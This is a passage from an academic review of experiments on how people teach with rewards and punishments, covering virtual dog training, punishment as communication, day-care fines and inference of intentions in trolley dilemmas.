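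An action-signalling dog learns the right lesson from the original feedback. Suppose it starts out considering stepping forward and staying put equally likely to be correct at the gate, and going in and stepping back equally likely to be correct at the doorstep. The reward for stepping forward raises the probability that this is correct from 0.5 to 0.88. If the dog then steps back, the punishment lowers the probability that stepping back is correct to 0.27, so the probability that going in is correct rises to 0.73 before anyone has rewarded it. Once the dog goes in and gets its treat, that probability rises to 0.95. A reward-maximising dog would welcome a second trip round the loop, but the trip only makes this dog more certain that it should not step back.

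### Teaching one step at a time

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online helped train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and together they covered every possible step. The participants responded on a slider with marks for a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and treats.

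The teachers also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to no feedback, and 35 of the 39 thought it would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. The researchers used these answers to count a loop through the garden as positive only if the teacher who created it thought a dog would find it worthwhile. By this test, 36 of the 39 knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle. "Knowingly" slightly overstates the result, because the teachers had agreed that a dog would like such a mixture but nobody had asked whether they noticed the loop. The largest loop went up the path, across, and back down through the garden, and it gave a dog +1.20 on average. In an earlier report on the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one teacher whose feedback resembled what a reward-maximising learner needs.

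The slider mixed physical and verbal feedback, so the teachers might have used shocks and treats as incentives and words as messages. In Experiment 1b, 40 new participants used a physical scale, running from an electric shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and another 40 used a verbal scale, running from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback with positive cycles, as did 35 in the verbal group, so people seem to have used shocks much as they used harsh words.

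### Do teachers adapt?

A good trainer might reward every step at first and then withdraw the rewards as the dog improves, which would eventually remove the cycles. In Experiment 2a, 37 people each taught one dog over eight "days". They believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had scripted its progress. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, and on day eight it walked around the largest loop. The net reward for that loop was still +0.67 on average, and it was positive for 24 of the 37 teachers.

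Experiment 2b gave 41 other people a longer run of seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop. The average gain was only 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. Praise for the correct intermediate steps had fallen steadily but still averaged 0.43. The decline fits both accounts, since a trainer might be removing an incentive, and a teacher might see little point in repeating a message the dog had clearly understood.

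Experiment 3 separates these explanations better because the learners actually learned. Three versions each had 180 participants, divided equally among six learning algorithms. Two were action-signalling, with different priors. The other four were reward-maximising. They either planned ahead with a map of the grid or learned by trial and error, and they began either optimistic or neutral about untried steps. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each. In one version the dogs took a random step a fifth of the time, and in another they never did. In the last version, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without dirtying a white carpet.

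Teachers in every condition got their learner to stay on the path. They could teach the action-signalling learners the whole task, but they often failed with the reward-maximising ones, which collected praise along the path and did not enter the house. Those learners could learn the task from different feedback. When the researchers simulated a teacher who punished garden steps and backtracking and gave a high reward only for reaching the house, all six algorithms learned it.

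Teachers whose learners were exploiting them did not cut the intermediate rewards any faster than teachers whose learners were doing well. In the version with exploring dogs, the learners that planned ahead, and so exploited the rewards best, even received more praise for intermediate steps than the trial-and-error learners did. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of how people interpret such algorithms, says this way of judging a learner may be a reasonable teaching strategy, but interprets the cycles as a sign that people misunderstand how the algorithms work.

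This is good evidence that people were not designing incentives. Their promised bonus depended on how well the learner later did alone, so they had a reason to change a method that was failing. It is weaker evidence that they were deliberately sending messages. Few people can work out a penalty of 0.71 in their heads, so a teacher might intend an incentive and get it wrong. But someone who meant the biscuits as an incentive would probably have noticed after a few days that she was rewarding the dog for walking in circles. A teacher who thought the dog had misunderstood would have repeated the signal, which is closer to what people did.

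### Teachers who rewarded places

When the researchers grouped the 39 teachers in Experiment 1a by their patterns of feedback, only 15 fitted the action-signalling pattern of rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. The 2015 report used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and 5, so the boundaries between groups are not sharp.

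Neither learner model predicted the teachers who rewarded the dog for where it was, and neither learner would do well with them. A reward-maximising dog could walk back and forth along the path and be praised in both directions. An action-signalling dog praised equally for going forward and back would have no reason to think one was more correct than the other. Most of these teachers understood the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting to the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later, or that they assumed the dog already distinguished path from garden.

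These teachers may also have been teaching something closer to a norm, since a norm usually leaves many actions acceptable. An office that forbids junior staff to write to clients does not prescribe how they spend the rest of the day. The action-signalling learner assumes that exactly one action is correct in each place, so it cannot represent that walking either way along the path is fine. It is a good model of someone learning a route, but a learner of norms would need hypotheses about what is permitted.

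Teachers also respond to what a learner seems to be thinking. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, had 243 people guide a learner towards one of 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape and colour. The learner had just found the right shape and colour. Its next choice again had two correct features, but which two depended on the condition:

| What the learner did next | Average feedback (−2 to +2) |
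|---|---|
| Kept the shape, and swapped the colour for a newly correct pattern | −0.27 |
| Kept the colour, and swapped the shape for a newly correct pattern | −0.93 |
| Dropped both, and found a correct tone and pattern | −1.32 |

All three choices were equally close to the target and earned the same single point, so a teacher rewarding only closeness would have treated them alike. Teachers responded most harshly to the learner who found two new features, even though that learner gave them the best chance to convey something new. Sarin and Cushman think that teachers wanted to secure what they and the learner already agreed on before moving ahead. A simpler possibility is that a learner seems inattentive when it abandons what it just got right. Under either explanation, the teachers were judging more than the latest action.

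### A dog that thinks only of the next biscuit

The positive reward cycles have another possible explanation. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that one variant of the action-signalling learner, which averages the feedback for each action in each place, is mathematically identical to a reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of zero. People whose feedback suits an action-signalling dog might therefore be picturing a dog that wants biscuits but considers only the next one.

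To test what people assume, Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 participants to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door and had to learn to go home from any tile, so the teacher first had to lure it away. An ideal teacher who knows how the dog learns needs 11 steps on average, however much the dog cares about future rewards. Participants taught fairly efficiently when the dog learned fast and cared little about future rewards, though they fell short of the ideal. Showing them how each response would change the dog's internal values helped only a little.

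An impatient learner that seeks reward fits much of the evidence about as well as one that treats feedback as messages. People's answers about dogs' preferences count somewhat against the impatient learner, because a dog that would accept two scoldings for the sake of four later praises must care about more than the present moment. However, people can believe that a dog would enjoy a sequence of events without believing that it would plan for them. The two kinds of learner are easier to tell apart once the teacher stops giving feedback.

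### Why a lesson can outlast the teacher

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that learners do better to treat a teacher's feedback as information. They distinguish reward, what a creature finds pleasant in itself, from value, its forecast of the rewards an action will lead to. Honey is rewarding, and opening the jar is valuable because it leads to the honey. When a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, the incentive account treats the praise as a reward, while Ho and colleagues (2017) treat it as information about the value of sharing. The father knows that sharing leads to good things, such as lasting friendships, and his daughter can adopt his estimate before she has made the friends.

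The difference matters when he leaves the room. If his praise was the reward, sharing now brings her no reward, so its value to her declines, which psychologists call extinction. If his praise was information, his absence gives her no new evidence about sharing, so she has no reason to revise her opinion of it. In the meantime she may discover the friendships for herself or come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. The researchers accept that the lesson will eventually fade if neither happens.

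This argument depends on the action-signalling model's assumption that silence carries no information, which is often false. In the architects' office, silence from a strict manager was good evidence that the email was harmless. If a father who has always praised sharing watches his daughter share and says nothing, she might reasonably wonder whether he has changed his mind. She should disregard his silence only when it has an ordinary explanation, such as his being at work. A clever daughter who only wanted praise would instead share only when he was there to see it.

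A child who treats punishment as information can also learn about actions that nobody has punished. In another of the paper's examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair beside a kitchen counter to get something shiny, which his mother knows is a butcher's knife, and she punishes him for climbing. If he treats the punishment as an unpleasant result of using that chair, he has a reason to find another way up. But if he asks himself why she punished him, he may see that the chair and the counter were part of his plan to get the shiny object, and infer that she doesn't want him to reach it.

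Observations of children at home fit the argument fairly well. According to Ho and colleagues (2017), four- and five-year-olds often follow their mothers' rules about putting toys away, or leaving certain toys alone, when their mothers are out of the room. Two- and three-year-olds follow them much less often. Children are also more likely to adopt a rule as their own when feedback has been mild and sparse than when they need constant rewards and punishments. The direction of cause is uncertain because parents may use mild feedback on children who would have cooperated anyway.

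### Why animals rarely teach by punishing

Animals learn well from rewards and punishments, so biologists expected them to use both to teach their young and to enforce cooperation, but they have found few clear cases. In one study of macaques, mothers puckered their lips to encourage infants to walk towards them, but the infants who received this encouragement walked significantly more in only one week out of 12. Meerkats teach their pups to handle scorpions by bringing them dead or disabled ones to practise on, without rewarding or punishing what the pups do. Wild pied babblers make a purring call when they feed their nestlings and later use it to draw the young birds to new food. This teaches the chicks to associate the call with food, but it doesn't reward or punish their actions.

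The case closest to human practice is cowbird courtship. A female responds to some of a male's songs with a stroke of her wing, and he then sings those songs more often. Ho and colleagues (2017) regard this as real teaching by feedback, though limited to one narrow purpose.

They argue that such teaching is scarce because the learner has to recognise that a reward or punishment is a message, infer what the teacher had in mind, and sometimes adopt the teacher's preferences. If the learner lacks these abilities, the teacher has to shape behaviour through incentives alone, which means watching every step and blocking every cycle of actions that the learner could repeat for a net gain in reward. For a parent, the effort would often outweigh the benefit.

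The explanation is plausible but hard to test against its rivals. Biologists have suggested that animals lack the language to explain a punishment, though Ho and colleagues (2017) reply that people can often work out the reason without words. Human trainers also use food to teach animals long sequences of actions, which suggests that the main obstacle may be that few animals have the patience and foresight to plan a lesson, rather than that learners can't read messages. Teaching by feedback may also be more common than it appears, because field researchers have trouble telling it apart from ordinary aggression over food or territory.

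### Reinforcement works on people too

Plain incentives often work well on people, though one might expect them to work badly if people read feedback as information. A review of 41 studies, cited by Ho and colleagues (2017), concluded that praise and reprimands make children more likely to do what their parents ask. But this does not show whether children treat the feedback as an incentive or as information, since both accounts predict that a child will obey a parent who is present.

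A trial by Cooke and colleagues in 2011 is more informative, because it followed children after the rewards had stopped. The researchers gave children stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, both groups were still eating more of it than children who had only been given chances to taste it. On a simple incentive account, the children given stickers should have gone back to refusing the vegetable. Ho and colleagues (2017) take this result as evidence that children adopt other people's preferences. But the stickers may have persuaded the children to eat enough of the vegetable to get used to it, in which case an incentive started the habit and the children didn't need to interpret the stickers as a message.

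Two other findings are harder to explain by incentives alone. First, psychologists studying classrooms found that students usually take praise as good news about their ability and criticism as bad news. The pattern reverses when students believe the teacher already knows their ability, because praise then suggests that she expected little of them and criticism suggests that she expected more. The effect of the words depends on what the student thinks the teacher knows, whereas the value of a reward such as food does not depend on the giver's opinion of the recipient. Second, rewards that people see as attempts to control them tend to reduce their interest in an activity, while positive feedback that they see as information about their competence tends to increase it.

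Even so, the messages cannot be wholly separate from the incentives. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can mean "correct", and a punishment "incorrect", only because rewards are pleasant and punishments are not. A parent who gives a sweet to mark good behaviour relies on the child's liking for sweets to make the meaning clear. If the signals were arbitrary, sweets could just as easily mean "wrong" and slaps "right", but no child would find that code natural.

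## Experiments on how people use and read punishment

In four experiments by Sarin and colleagues, people seemed to think that a punishment need not hurt at all to communicate that an act was wrong, as long as the target could tell what the punishment was for.

### Punishments that cost the target nothing

Suppose a man never washes up, and one evening his flatmate lines up his dirty pans on his desk. Moving them takes him only half a minute, but he will almost certainly understand why she did it. If she had instead withheld ten pounds without explanation when they settled the electricity bill, he might think she had miscalculated. On the incentive account, losing the ten pounds should do more to change his habits because it is the larger loss.

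In the first experiment, people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) called these punishments "costless" in *Punishment*, an earlier summary of the same work. That term makes the contrast with an incentive clearer. The second experiment found that people systematically preferred the harmless punishment in some situations. In the third, they readily looked for the message in a punishment and inferred what it was. In the fourth, they expected the target to learn more when the intention behind the punishment was easier to infer. The intention behind the pans is easy to infer because they point to the washing-up, whereas a missing ten pounds could have many explanations.

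The first and fourth experiments measured what people expect punishment to do, and the second measured which punishment they favour. The third came closest to measuring behaviour, because people had to interpret a punishment, but none of the four shows that punishment changes what the target does. The expectations still matter, because a target who assumes that punishments are messages will look for the message, and a punisher who counts on this can be gentle.

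An incentive theorist could reasonably reply that the pans may work as a warning. A flatmate who goes to that trouble today may throw the pans out next week, so people may expect harmless punishments to succeed because they imagine something worse will follow. A fair test would need a punisher who everyone knows can do nothing more, such as a flatmate who is moving out in the morning.

Cushman, Sarin and Ho (2022), in *Punishment as communication*, present the general case for treating punishment as a communicative act. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) draw a practical consequence from this research. When it is unclear whether someone did anything wrong, a heavy punishment may look disproportionate, and people regard unfair treatment as a wrong in itself. If punishment is mainly meant to communicate, a milder response may convey the message without that risk. This is sensible, but mild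 responses are often vague. If a woman makes a remark that might have been a joke and her colleague is then a little cool towards her at lunch, she may have no idea why. The fourth experiment suggests that she would learn very little.

*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports an experiment on how people actually behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who had cooperated punished a defecting partner less if they could first tell the partner how they felt. Expressing the feelings privately did not have this effect, so venting alone does not explain the reduction. Telling the partner had no detectable effect on how much players punished a defector after defecting themselves, or on how much they punished a partner for cooperating.

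Punishment fell but did not come close to disappearing. If players punished only to convey anger, those who had already conveyed it should have stopped paying to punish. Perhaps they also wanted the defector to have less money. Or perhaps they thought an angry message would not be believed without a loss to back it up, because it costs nothing to send. Ryu and Sewell make the same argument about prisons.

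### Giving up severity to give a reason

A better way to find out how much punishers value being understood is to make them sacrifice something for it. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, did this with pairs of strangers online. Each pair had to complete 50 tedious tasks, dragging sliders to set positions. One person, the allocator, divided the work, and each would earn $1.50 whatever the split. The researchers let allocators choose only between doing ten tasks and doing five, but did not tell the recipients this, so every recipient believed that a stranger had freely left them with at least 40.

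The researchers then announced a surprise bonus of a dollar each. A recipient could leave the allocator's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents, at no personal cost. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message to the allocator, and the content of the message varied between four groups of about 200 recipients.

| What the allocator learned from a 50-cent cut | Chose no cut | Chose 50 cents | Chose 90 cents |
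|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| The size of the cut | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| The size and the reason | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| The size, the reason and who decided on it | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When recipients could give the reason, the share who chose the 50-cent cut doubled. The share who did not punish the allocator hardly changed, so the increase came mostly from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. They gave up 40 cents of punishment to explain themselves, and the average cut fell from about 48 cents to 43.

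Telling the allocator about the cut without giving a reason made little difference, and the six-point rise could be chance. Recipients also did not seem eager to take credit, as adding that the partner had made the decision lowered the share from 41% to 34%, though this too could be chance. They mainly wanted the allocator to know the reason for the cut.

Recipients may have chosen to send a reproach because it would hurt the allocator more. An allocator who reads that she was unfair probably feels worse than one who reads only that she has lost 50 cents. Molnar and colleagues therefore asked recipients how bad and how guilty each option would make the allocator feel, and whether it would make the allocator treat other people better. They concluded that recipients cared about the allocator's understanding for its own sake, and that neither a wish to cause suffering nor a wish to deter could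 explain the results. This is probably right about many recipients, but they answered these questions after they had chosen, when they may have wanted to give a respectable reason for their choice.

In an earlier study, 194 people could cut an imaginary partner's bonus by any amount and choose freely among the messages. Of the 169 who made a cut, 63% gave the reason. But 23% of those who took the whole dollar sent no message. One of them wrote that the partner "does not deserve an explanation", treating an explanation as a courtesy and withholding it as part of the punishment. A few people sent a reproach without cutting the bonus.

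The same researchers looked at nearly 100 true revenge stories on Quora. According to Chicago Booth's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After*, the best predictor of a story's views and votes was whether the wrongdoer learned the reason for the revenge. This is evidence about what readers enjoy, and readers may want a satisfying ending more than avengers do.

### When the offender answers

Punishers who want the offender to understand should be more satisfied when he shows that he has understood. In a series of experiments, the psychologists Friederike Funk and Mario Gollwitzer and the philosopher Victoria McGeer found that punishment satisfied victims only if it changed the offender's attitude. Funk summarized the finding in PsyPost's *Victims want to change not just punish offenders* (2014) by saying that "it is not the act itself that makes punishment satisfying".

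Earlier laboratory work had pointed the same way, less clearly. In one study that the British Psychological Society described, some students could take revenge on a partner who had wronged them, while others saw the partner lose money by chance. Both groups were equally satisfied, which suggests that they cared about the loss and not about who caused it. But among the students who took revenge, those who got a message suggesting that the partner understood he had done wrong tended to be more satisfied than those who heard nothing. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet* compares two explanations of such findings, that victims want the offender to suffer as they did and that they want him to understand why he is suffering. The studies it covers supported the second much more strongly. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice*, cite another of Funk's results: among people who had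 punished a wrongdoer in the laboratory, how much they thought he had suffered did not correlate with their overall sense that justice had been done.

But a contrite reply can please a victim for more than one reason. In *Revenge enables reconciliation*, Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues distinguish the wish to change an offender's mind from the wish to recover the status and power that the offence took away. An offender who writes back that he was wrong satisfies both wishes. To separate them, an experiment would need an offender who improves without deferring to the victim, such as one who tells a third person that he has changed but never writes to the victim.

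These results also help explain why revenge often disappoints. *The paradoxical consequences of revenge (2008)* reports three studies in which people expected to feel better after punishing someone, but punishers kept brooding about the offender while those who had no chance to punish moved on. Punishers who hear nothing back don't know whether the offender understood the message, which would be a good reason to keep thinking about the offender.

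Laboratory offences are small, and victims of burglary or assault may want different things than participants in these experiments do. Bauer and Poama had about 900 people judge a rape case and then say what punishment is for. Their results suggest that neither a majority nor even a plurality of people consider the offender's suffering the most important aim. The results were mixed on whether people think suffering alone is enough for justice.

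### Punishing people who will never know

The evidence so far suggests that punishers are trying to communicate, but some of them also punish when they know that the target will not find out. A theory that treats punishment purely as a message does not obviously explain this.

The best evidence comes from *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, by Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr. Its main participants were 111 men, who each played 54 games with different partners. In each game, the participant and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee, and the researchers multiplied whatever he received. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half to one of them, while a computer decided what the other got back. The participant then received another five francs and could spend any of it to punish the trustee, who lost 20 centimes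 for every ten spent.

In the open condition, the trustee would get a letter about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he would get no letter and could not work out the punishment from his payment, because he did not know how much he had received in total or how much the computer had sent back for him. Participants had to pass a quiz on this before they started.

When the men were the victims, the effect of the trustee's stinginess on how much they spent to punish him was *d* = 0.99 in the open condition and 0.74 in the hidden one. (Cohen's *d* measures the size of an effect, and psychologists usually count 0.8 as large.) When the bystander was the victim, the effects were 0.70 and 0.47, and the 0.47 effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer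 had chosen it for him, so they were not simply evening out incomes.

Participants described themselves differently, rating retributive motives at 1.75 and deterrent motives at 3.06 on a five-point scale. Among men, the deterrent ratings predicted how much more they spent on punishing a stingy trustee when the trustee would find out. The retributive ratings did not predict anyone's behaviour, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people why they punish.

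In three studies, including one with real money, Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the target would not find out (*Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, 2013). By contrast, Crockett and her colleagues found that people punished more when the target would find out, but in both sets of studies people still punished when the target would not. In Molnar and colleagues' experiment, 63% of the recipients whose allocators would learn nothing also made a cut.

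One reply on behalf of the communicative account is that people punish out of habit. People gesture on the telephone even though the listener can't see them, and gesturing is still related to communication. In daily life the targets of punishment usually find out, so people may have acquired a taste for punishing that persists even when a laboratory rule keeps the punishment hidden. This is a reasonable explanation of how the taste arose, but it implies that the punisher may want only for the other person to have less at that moment. Defenders of this reply also have to explain why the participants, who understood the rule well enough to spend less when punishment was hidden, did not stop altogether.

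Another reply is that a hidden punishment expresses disapproval without communicating it, like an entry in Wringe's secret diary. This may be true of some punishers, but it replaces the communicative account with a weaker one. It also fits poorly with the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where players who had expressed their feelings in private went on punishing as before. If they were punishing to vent disapproval, writing it down should have made them punish less.

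Defenders can also point out that Crockett's participants punished more when the trustee would find out. These participants may only have wanted to hurt the trustee's feelings, but Molnar and colleagues' results make this less likely, since punishers had little interest in sending news of the cut unless it came with a reason. The Swiss games also support the defenders, because the few participants who punished trustees for returning a fair half had no norm to communicate, and they spent no more when the trustee would find out.

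The most plausible conclusion is that punishers have more than one goal, and that many would pay something to achieve each. If so, people do not punish only to communicate. Hidden punishments cannot test whether people who learn of a punishment treat it as a message, because nobody learns of a hidden one.

### What a punishment suggests about the act

Jessica Bregant, Eugene Caruso and Alex Shaw studied what people infer about an act when all they know is that others punish it. They made up acts so that nobody could already have an opinion about them. In the first experiment in *Crime Because Punishment?*, 270 people read about a planet whose inhabitants sometimes "blick" and sometimes "gomp". One group learned that the aliens punish blicking but not gomping. Another learned that they generally dislike an alien who blicks but not one who gomps. A third group learned that one act brings punishment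 but no dislike, while the other brings dislike but no punishment. Participants then judged the acts.

The comparison with dislike matters because any bad reaction suggests that an act breaks some norm. Children learn early to distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. The difference is usually that breaking a moral rule harms someone. Across four experiments with 890 people, both punishment and dislike affected moral judgments, but punishment was an especially good signal of harm. Later experiments also included questions about disgust and used familiar acts as well as invented ones.

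The invented acts keep out prior opinions, but they also leave participants with almost no other information, so someone who hears one fact about blicking will naturally use it to rate the act. Some of the descriptions had one alien blicking another, which suggests a possible victim and makes harm easy to imagine. Participants must also have trusted the alien authorities somewhat, since Radkani and colleagues found that punishment changes opinions much less when the punisher does not care much about justice. The effect is probably weaker for acts that people know well and for authorities they distrust.

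Earlier research established that people set punishments largely by how much harm an act did. If they also judge the harm by the punishment, a mistake can keep itself going. A legislature that imposes a long sentence for a fairly harmless act may persuade the public that the act is dangerous, and later legislators may cite public opinion as a reason to keep the sentence.

A failure to punish may mislead people in the opposite direction. In a study by Bregant, Shaw and Katherine Kinzler, children between five and eight overwhelmingly said that stealing was not "bad" in a world where thieves are never punished. The researchers have similar worries about unprosecuted financial crimes. Adults have less excuse for drawing this conclusion, because a lax punisher's failure to act is weak evidence that an act is acceptable. If people know that fraud is hard to prove, the small number of trials should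 do little to persuade them that it is harmless.

Punishment also affects how people see the victim. In experiments by the legal scholar Kenworthey Bilz, which *Crime Because Punishment?* describes, punishing an offender lowered the offender's standing and raised the victim's, for a variety of crimes. In the study of children, participants liked the victim of a theft more if someone had punished the thief. These findings are close to Hampton's later theory of what punishment expresses, but Hampton thought that victims have the same worth whether or not anyone punishes the offender. The experiments measured how highly other people regard victims, which is less stable.

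### Repainting the fence

Suppose a boy sprays paint on a neighbour's fence. His parents could keep him home from football for a month or make him repaint the fence. *Undoing harm* (Mott and Solomon, 2025) distinguishes person-oriented punishments, which aim to harm the recipient, from action-oriented punishments, which aim to undo what the recipient did. The football ban is person-oriented and the repainting is action-oriented. In the paper's first study, people took action-oriented punishments as a stronger sign that the recipient would change for the better.

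Mott and Solomon's second study counts against two possible explanations for this result. One is that parents who choose the repainting may seem kinder, and kind parents may bring up better sons. The other is that the work itself may do the boy good, because a boy who spends Saturday repainting learns how much trouble he caused. In the study, people's predictions depended on what the recipient believed about his punishment, not on what the punisher intended or what the punishment really was.

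Their third study described recipients who misunderstood the intent behind their punishment. For example, the boy's parents might want him to repair the damage, while he thinks they picked the nastiest job they could find. Participants then predicted his future as if the punishment had been designed to hurt him. They were more hopeful about recipients who mistook a person-oriented punishment for an action-oriented one. Participants' judgments about what the recipient had learned accounted statistically for the difference, as one would expect if they thought a punishment's effect depends on what the recipient takes from it.

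This goes beyond the usual finding that punishment conveys that an act was wrong, since both punishments convey that. But like most of Sarin and colleagues' results, these are predictions, and nobody tracked whether real boys sprayed fences again. Offenders also can't undo many wrongs. They can repaint a fence or return a cashbox, but they can't take back an assault, so a purely action-oriented punishment may not exist for some of the worst crimes.

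*Making sense of punishment* (Vel-Palumbo, 2023) reports four studies with 1,189 people on how the punisher's manner affects the way wrongdoers interpret punishment. When the punisher communicated respectfully, wrongdoers were more likely to think that the punishment was meant to repair the wrongdoer's relationship with the group, and less likely to suspect malice or self-interest. So if the boy's parents sneer as they hand him the brush, he could suspect malice even though they chose the better punishment.

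### The day-care fines

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied a fine that seems to have conveyed the opposite of what was intended. *Crime Because Punishment?* recounts their study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which took place in Israeli day-care centres. Parents had signed a contract promising to collect their children on time, but it set no penalty for lateness. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Some of the centres then began charging parents who were more than ten minutes late ten shekels per child, about $2.72 at the time.

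Lateness rose steadily. After 12 weeks, the centres with the fine had nearly twice as many late parents as before. When they dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the new level.

A small fine is a small incentive, so the incentive account predicts a slight improvement, or at worst no change. Gneezy and Rustichini argued that the fine had changed the norm. Parents had felt obliged to come on time, and now they thought of lateness as something they could pay for. Unlike Grice with his half-crown, the parents apparently saw no insult in losing such a small sum, perhaps because an extra half-hour of childcare is something people do buy.

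A count of late parents does not show what they were thinking, and another explanation fits the result equally well. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late. The centre might have complained, or even refused to keep the child. The fine suggested that the worst they had to fear was a bill for ten shekels. On this explanation, parents learned that lateness was cheap, but nothing new about whether it was wrong. This also accounts for what happened after the fine was dropped, since its removal gave them no reason to fear anything worse. Parents learned something from the fine on both explanations, but only on Gneezy and Rustichini's did it change the norm. The study also gives no reason to think that a large fine would have had the same effect.

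Small fines don't always work this way. Patricia Funk studied five Swiss cantons that repealed laws requiring citizens to vote. The fines for not voting had usually been a dollar or less, too little to frighten anyone, yet turnout fell by 6 to 10% after the repeals. She concluded that the laws had mattered because they expressed a duty to vote. This is also an inference, since she observed the change in turnout but not voters' reasons for it. But voters had little reason to see the fine as a price, because nobody was selling them anything.

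A day-care centre could test the rival explanations by charging the same ten shekels but also telling parents about a teacher who missed her bus because she had to wait. This should make some parents punctual again if they had come to see lateness as a service, but it should make much less difference if they had only learned that nothing worse would happen to them.

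## Inferring the offender's intention and the rule that was broken

The day-care parents knew that the fine was for being late, but someone who watches a stranger being punished often has to work out what the punishment was for. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a town sees a man leave a café with someone else's umbrella, and the owner shouts at him from the doorway. She has to infer what the man was trying to do before she can infer which rule he broke. If he was stealing, she learns nothing new about the town, since she already knew that people disapprove of theft. If he took the wrong umbrella by mistake, she may learn that people there expect customers to check whose umbrella they are taking.

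### Working backwards from the act

People usually do what they think will get them what they want, so an observer can infer an offender's desires and beliefs from what he did. She estimates how likely each possible combination of desires and beliefs would have made the act, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination is. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described this way of understanding other people as inverse planning.

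Suppose one customer in a hundred would steal an umbrella, and a thief would take this one 90% of the time. Suppose also that the man's own umbrella looks almost the same, so an honest customer in his place would take the wrong one 10% of the time. The probability that he was stealing is then 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%. If his own umbrella is bright yellow and the one he took is black, an honest customer might make the mistake only one time in a thousand, and the probability of theft rises to about 90%. The owner loses the same umbrella either way, but the man probably took it by accident in the first case and broke a rule in the second.

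Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give an example in which even the movement is the same. You raise your hand and hit a woman who has suddenly stood up from her chair. People may blame you more if you raised your hand to hit her than if you raised it because you were eager to answer a question.

The woman at the café could also apply inverse planning to the owner and ask why he shouted. That would make her problem harder, because she would be uncertain about two people's motives at once.

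### Intended effects and side effects

Knowing what someone wanted and believed is not enough to tell what he intended, because most acts have several foreseeable effects. A man who plays the drums at midnight gets practice and wakes his neighbour. A natural test of whether he meant to wake her is whether he would still have played if she had been away.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, turned this test into a computational model. They represent a decision as an influence diagram, which is a network that links a person's choices to the events they affect, and those events to how much she values them. The model first finds σ\*, the plan with the highest expected value for her. It then removes a set of effects *I* from the diagram and finds the best plan again. She intended those effects if the best plan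 changes, and if no smaller set of effects would have changed it:

σ\* without *I* ≠ σ\*

The usual test cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch. In the simplest case, the switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If she values each life equally, she throws the switch. She would also throw it if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. If nobody were on the main track, she would not throw it, so she intends to save the five.

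In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. Without the collision, throwing the switch would be pointless, so she intends the trolley to hit him. But she would throw it even if he were going to survive, so she does not intend to kill him. Earlier experiments had found that people consider throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case, although the same number of people are saved and killed. The difference in intention could explain this.

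The model evaluates whole plans, which matters because punishers often step in before a plan is complete. In a third case, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards five people, but she has done nothing terrible if she is about to throw the second.

An observer is usually unsure what the person values and which norms she follows. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore infer her intentions (*I*), desires (*D*) and norms (*N*) together from her action (*A*):

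P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

In practice, a computer program tries many sets of desires and norms, calculates what someone with each set would do, and keeps the sets that lead to the observed action.

To test the model, the researchers gave 100 people stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The stories used 11 arrangements of people on the tracks, some including Hank's brother. Participants always thought it more likely that he meant to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. They most strongly suspected that he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he followed a norm of valuing loved ones more, and they were surer of this the more strangers he sacrificed.

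The model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.97. The model had five adjustable parameters, but a version with three still reached 0.95. This is good evidence about how people combine what they know. But the participants knew exactly who was on each track and what the switch did, and people who see a real punishment seldom know the offender's options so well.

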